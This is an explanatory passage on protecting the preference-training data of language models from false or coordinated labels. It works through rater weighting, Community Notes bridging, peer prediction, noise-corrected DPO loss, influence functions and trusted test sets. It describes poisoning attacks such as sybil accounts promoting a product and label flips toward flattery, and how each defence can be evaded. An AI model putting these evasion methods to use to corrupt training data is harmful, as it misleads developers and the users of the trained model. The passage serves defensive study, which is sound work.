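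An account that makes predictions worse loses its reputation and then has no influence. Its net harm can't exceed the reputation it started with, so a thousand accounts that each start with 0.00001 can add at most 0.01 to the total squared error. Copying other raters doesn't help an account gain reputation, because repeating information the system already has doesn't improve the prediction.

The limit also wastes information from honest newcomers until they have built up a reputation. A patient attacker can rate a hundred kettles accurately and then use that reputation to promote one blender. This benefits the blender's manufacturer, although the attacker's ratings taken together still leave the system better off.

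The method also depends on finding out later whether a rating was right. Alice eventually gives her own opinion of the blender, but nobody normally checks a vote on a forum answer. To use the method on preference pairs, a developer would have to collect trusted labels for some of them.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Another approach is to estimate how careful each rater is. Hidden test questions are no help with a chatbot's users, who write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless ones should choose it about half the time:

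share of choices for the stronger model = 1/2 + attentiveness × (share among attentive users − 1/2)

If attentive users choose the stronger model 74% of the time and one user does so 62% of the time, her estimated attentiveness is 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5, where both numbers are margins above the 50% expected from random choice. The developer can then discard the least attentive users' ratings or give them less weight. With 50 choices per user, chance would typically move this estimate by more than 0.25 in either direction, so the method needs many choices from each user.

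Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, using a reward model in place of human judgment. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point by one to six percentage points in four tests. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference because attentive and careless users looked alike.

The method works against random clicking but not against deliberate deception. A script that asks a good chatbot which answer is better would probably look very attentive, and so would a person who votes honestly except on questions about one type of product, such as blenders.

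### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, relies on a different kind of evidence. Volunteers write notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula at the centre of the system, which Meta also uses:

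predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The system looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. It infers viewpoints from how people rate, so raters don't have to state their politics. A note generally needs a helpfulness value above 0.40 to appear.

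Suppose the overall average and the raters' leniency add up to 0.3, and each rater has a viewpoint of either +0.5 or −0.5. One note gets 90 "helpful" ratings from the plus side and 10 "not helpful" ratings from the minus side. If the penalty is ignored, the best fit gives the note a helpfulness score of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 1, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. X would not show this note, although 90% of its ratings were "helpful". Another thousand "helpful" ratings from the plus side would not change its helpfulness score. A note that 80% of each side rated helpful would have a helpfulness score of 0.5, and X would show it.

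Buying many similar votes is therefore useless, but an attacker can build accounts that appear to disagree. In the example, if 15 false accounts with a viewpoint of −0.5 rated the rejected note as helpful, the minus side's average rating would rise from 0 to 0.6, and the note's helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.5.

Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, simulated the preparation for such an attack. They gave each of 100 false accounts a target viewpoint and had it rate 100 existing notes as someone with that viewpoint would. The accounts spread across most of the range of real users' viewpoints. Among notes with at least 10 ratings and a below-median score, the researchers found that fewer than 10 well-chosen ratings could push as many as 10.7% over the threshold. The analysis covered only the central formula, not X's other protections, such as its search for groups of accounts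 that rate together. X has since added defences against this attack.

It may be easier to block a good note than to promote a bad one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, none of the truly helpful notes appeared. The algorithm filters out raters who often contradict the consensus, but the dishonest raters had already shifted that consensus. X has since tightened its rating thresholds and, in late 2025, added a second scoring model for notes with few ratings, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

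A developer could use the same idea to keep only preference labels supported by people who usually disagree. This would require each person's rating history and many ratings per item, and it would discard a lot of data. Only 7.9% of the notes in X's data to January 2025 had "helpful" status, and 88% still needed more ratings. Some of the discarded preference pairs would record honest disagreement, which a model should learn about if it is meant to reflect what different people want.

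### Paying for honest answers

Hired raters may have financial reasons to lie or save effort. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites research on workers who misreport their preferences to gain influence or payment. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), aims to pay raters most when they answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists it among methods that can reward truthful opinions when nobody can immediately observe a correct answer.

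The method pays a rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and honest raters like 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. A rater who likes an answer has learned that it is probably good, so the chance that another honest rater will like it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If she dislikes the answer, the chance is 32%. The developer converts her report into a prediction of 68% or 32% and pays her $1 minus the prediction's squared error.

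| What the two raters do | Average payment to each rater |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | $0.78 |
| One lies and the other is honest | $0.65 for the liar |
| Both always approve, without reading | $0.90 |
| Both copy the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict | $0.90 |

A payment scheme from 2005 pays raters more for honesty than for lying if the other rater is honest, but it pays them most for agreeing on everything. Human colluders have to find each other and settle on a plan, but raters who consult the same chatbot get matching answers without doing either. In 2005 it was reasonable to treat agreement between independent people as a sign of honesty, but chatbots have weakened that assumption.

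A developer can compare some reports with those of a supervised rater, so that colluders earn nothing on those items by agreeing with each other. Another possible remedy is the method of Zhang, Pang and colleagues, which gives no credit for agreement that a chatbot's verdict could explain. Both require identifiable raters, and the first also requires paying the supervised ones.

### Correcting the loss for flipped labels

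A developer who can't identify the false labels may still be able to correct for them during training. The usual method changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Suppose random errors reverse a known share e of the labels. Let T be the loss for a pair's true label and F the loss for the reversed one. Ordinary training uses T with probability 1 − e and F with probability e, so its average loss is (1 − e)T + eF instead of T.

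To remove the error, multiply the loss for the recorded label by a number a, and subtract b times the loss for its reverse. The average becomes

(1 − e)(aT − bF) + e(aF − bT) = [(1 − e)a − eb]T + [ea − (1 − e)b]F

For this to equal T, the first square bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. The second condition gives b = ea / (1 − e). Substituting this into the first gives a = (1 − e) / (1 − 2e), and therefore b = e / (1 − 2e). The result is

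corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label) − e × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this loss to DPO and show that it also works for reward models. They used 10,000 preference pairs to train a model to write favourable film reviews, and reversed each label with a probability of 40%. Training on clean labels gave an average score of 0.99. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

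Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the correction requires about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as training on clean labels, or 25 times as many when e is 40%. The developer also has to know e. The researchers suggest trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data, but this could favour the wrong value if the held-out labels contain the same false votes.

Coordinated votes are a more serious problem because they don't strike at random. For a single pair of answers, minimising the corrected loss is equivalent to adjusting the observed share of votes:

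corrected share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

The table applies this to the earlier example in which 75% of honest judges prefer answer A. It assumes that the developer knows exactly how many labels are false.

| False labels | Observed share for A | Corrected share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, reversed at random | 70% | 75% |
| 40%, reversed at random | 55% | 75% |
| 10%, all for B | 67.5% | 71.9% |
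| 40%, all for B | 45% | 25% |

The correction repairs random errors perfectly. When 10% of the labels are one-sided votes, it recovers only part of the loss. When 40% are, it makes the result worse, because the formula strengthens B's false majority as if it were a real one weakened by random errors.

A small campaign can also get past this defence. In the earlier blender example, false pairs made up only 0.04% of the whole dataset, and setting e to that value would barely reduce the blender's false lead.

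### Finding the labels that do harm

Influence functions can help a developer find individual labels to inspect. They estimate how the model's loss on a small trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −(slope of trusted loss) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the pair's loss)

Each slope gives how fast a loss rises as each model parameter increases. H measures how sharply the slopes for the whole training set change as the parameters change, and so how strongly the other pairs counteract a change in the parameters. A positive influence means learning from the pair makes the model worse on the trusted set. For example, if a training label favours a long, rambling answer and the trusted labels favour short ones, the two slopes will tend to point in opposite directions and the influence will be positive.

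Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, reversed 6.6% of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs to favour longer answers. Given one reversed pair and one untouched pair, their method rated the reversed one as more harmful about 80% of the time. The figure was 71% when the reversed labels favoured flattery.

They then applied the method to the original labels in Anthropic's dataset, and people checked the 100 pairs it rated as most harmful. Of these, 47 had the wrong label, compared with 13 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. Because 38 had the right label and 15 were ties, rechecking the flagged pairs is better than deleting them all.

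The trusted set can be as small as 50 pairs, but it has to resemble the training data and cover the problem it is meant to detect. The method did much worse when the trusted pairs came from another dataset, and a trusted set about answer length would be unlikely to expose false votes for a blender. Processing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, after which the influence calculation took a minute and a half. The calculation is approximate, and its errors may grow with larger models.

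Developers can also remove suspicious pairs without checking each one. Shi and colleagues' method for choosing damaging label flips can also find pairs that seem to teach unsafe behaviour. Removing the worst 4% raised their smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and their larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 10% helped less, probably because the method began discarding useful examples.

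Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model and kept only the pairs whose answers it gave clearly different scores. They found that a second model trained on those pairs could do better than one trained on all the pairs. Since Wu found that errors in close pairs do the most damage, dropping those pairs should help. But the filter checks only the size of the gap, not which answer the label favours, so it would keep a false vote for an obviously bad answer.

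Collecting more labels for each pair would be more direct but expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that if opinion is fairly evenly divided, estimating people's preference on one pair to within 10 percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence level the developer wants.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters are real people who misreport their preferences to get their way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that ordinary preference training behaves somewhat like a Borda count, an election in which candidates get points according to their rank on each ballot. A voter in such an election can help her favourite by ranking its main rival last, even if she considers the rival second best. Similarly, a rater can reject good answers that compete with the kind she wants.

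*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one strategic rater can, in the worst case, make a model trained with an existing method almost worthless to the group. It also proves that, with k raters, any method that never rewards lying will in some cases give the group at most 1/k of the benefit it could have had. The second proof relies on the classic result that a completely manipulation-proof election rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

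One compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and combine them with a median. Suppose five raters' preferences for answers that mention a certain brand are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the last rater exaggerates his to 10. The average jumps from 0.26 to 2.06, but the median stays at 0.1. The full method also makes cautious assumptions where a rater has given little data. Under certain conditions, the incentive to lie shrinks as each rater rates more pairs.

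A median protects against a few people who exaggerate, but not against one person running many accounts (sybils). If the brand's owner controls three of the five accounts, he controls the median. The method also needs enough ratings from each person to estimate their preferences, so it can't be used on forum data or most thumbs-up clicks.

### A trusted test set

To find out whether any defence has worked, a developer needs separate labels from raters she knows and can observe at work. Such labels are too expensive for most training but may be affordable for a test.

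How many she needs depends on the size of the damage she wants to detect. Take the 0.9-point drop in accuracy that Wu measured after reversing 10% of the training labels. Suppose a clean model is right on 65% of pairs and a contaminated one on 64.1%, and the developer tests each on a different random sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs

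pairs per model = 7.85 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.641 × 0.359) / 0.009² ≈ 44,000

The 7.85 comes from those two error rates, and the products in brackets measure how much chance affects each model's result. If a rater needs three minutes per pair, labelling 44,000 pairs takes 2,200 hours.

Testing both models on the same pairs takes far fewer pairs, because only those on which exactly one model is right show a difference in accuracy. In Wu's experiment, about 11% of pairs met this condition, so the developer needs roughly 7.85 × 0.11 / 0.009², or 10,700 pairs. That is still more than the 8,552 in Wu's test set, where this kind of comparison detected the damage 64% of the time.

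Measuring reward margins, the score gaps between preferred and rejected answers, can reveal the same damage with far fewer pairs, because the gaps shrink even where the order of the answers does not change. With 10% of labels reversed, the average change in the gap was 0.36 times the standard deviation of the changes across pairs. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 7.85 / 0.36², or 61 pairs. However, different training settings or more disagreement among honest raters can also shrink the gaps, and one-sided votes may widen them. An unexpected change is therefore a reason to inspect the data, but not proof of contamination.

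All of these comparisons require a clean model, which a developer may not have if she suspects her data. She can train one model with the public votes and another without them, though the second will also lack whatever the honest votes would have taught it. Training each version several times would help her distinguish the effect of the votes from normal variation between training runs.

Tests on a narrow subject are the best way to detect a targeted campaign. Suppose false votes reduce a model's accuracy on pairs of answers to questions about blenders from 90% to 60%. If each model were tested on a separate sample, about 30 of these pairs per model would be enough to detect the drop. If only 0.2% of a general test set concerned blenders, overall accuracy would fall by 0.06 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take about ten million pairs per model.

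The developer still has to choose which subjects to test. Products, companies and political candidates are obvious choices because somebody stands to gain from favourable answers. She can find others by looking for subjects where the scores from the model trained with public votes differ most from those of the model trained without them.
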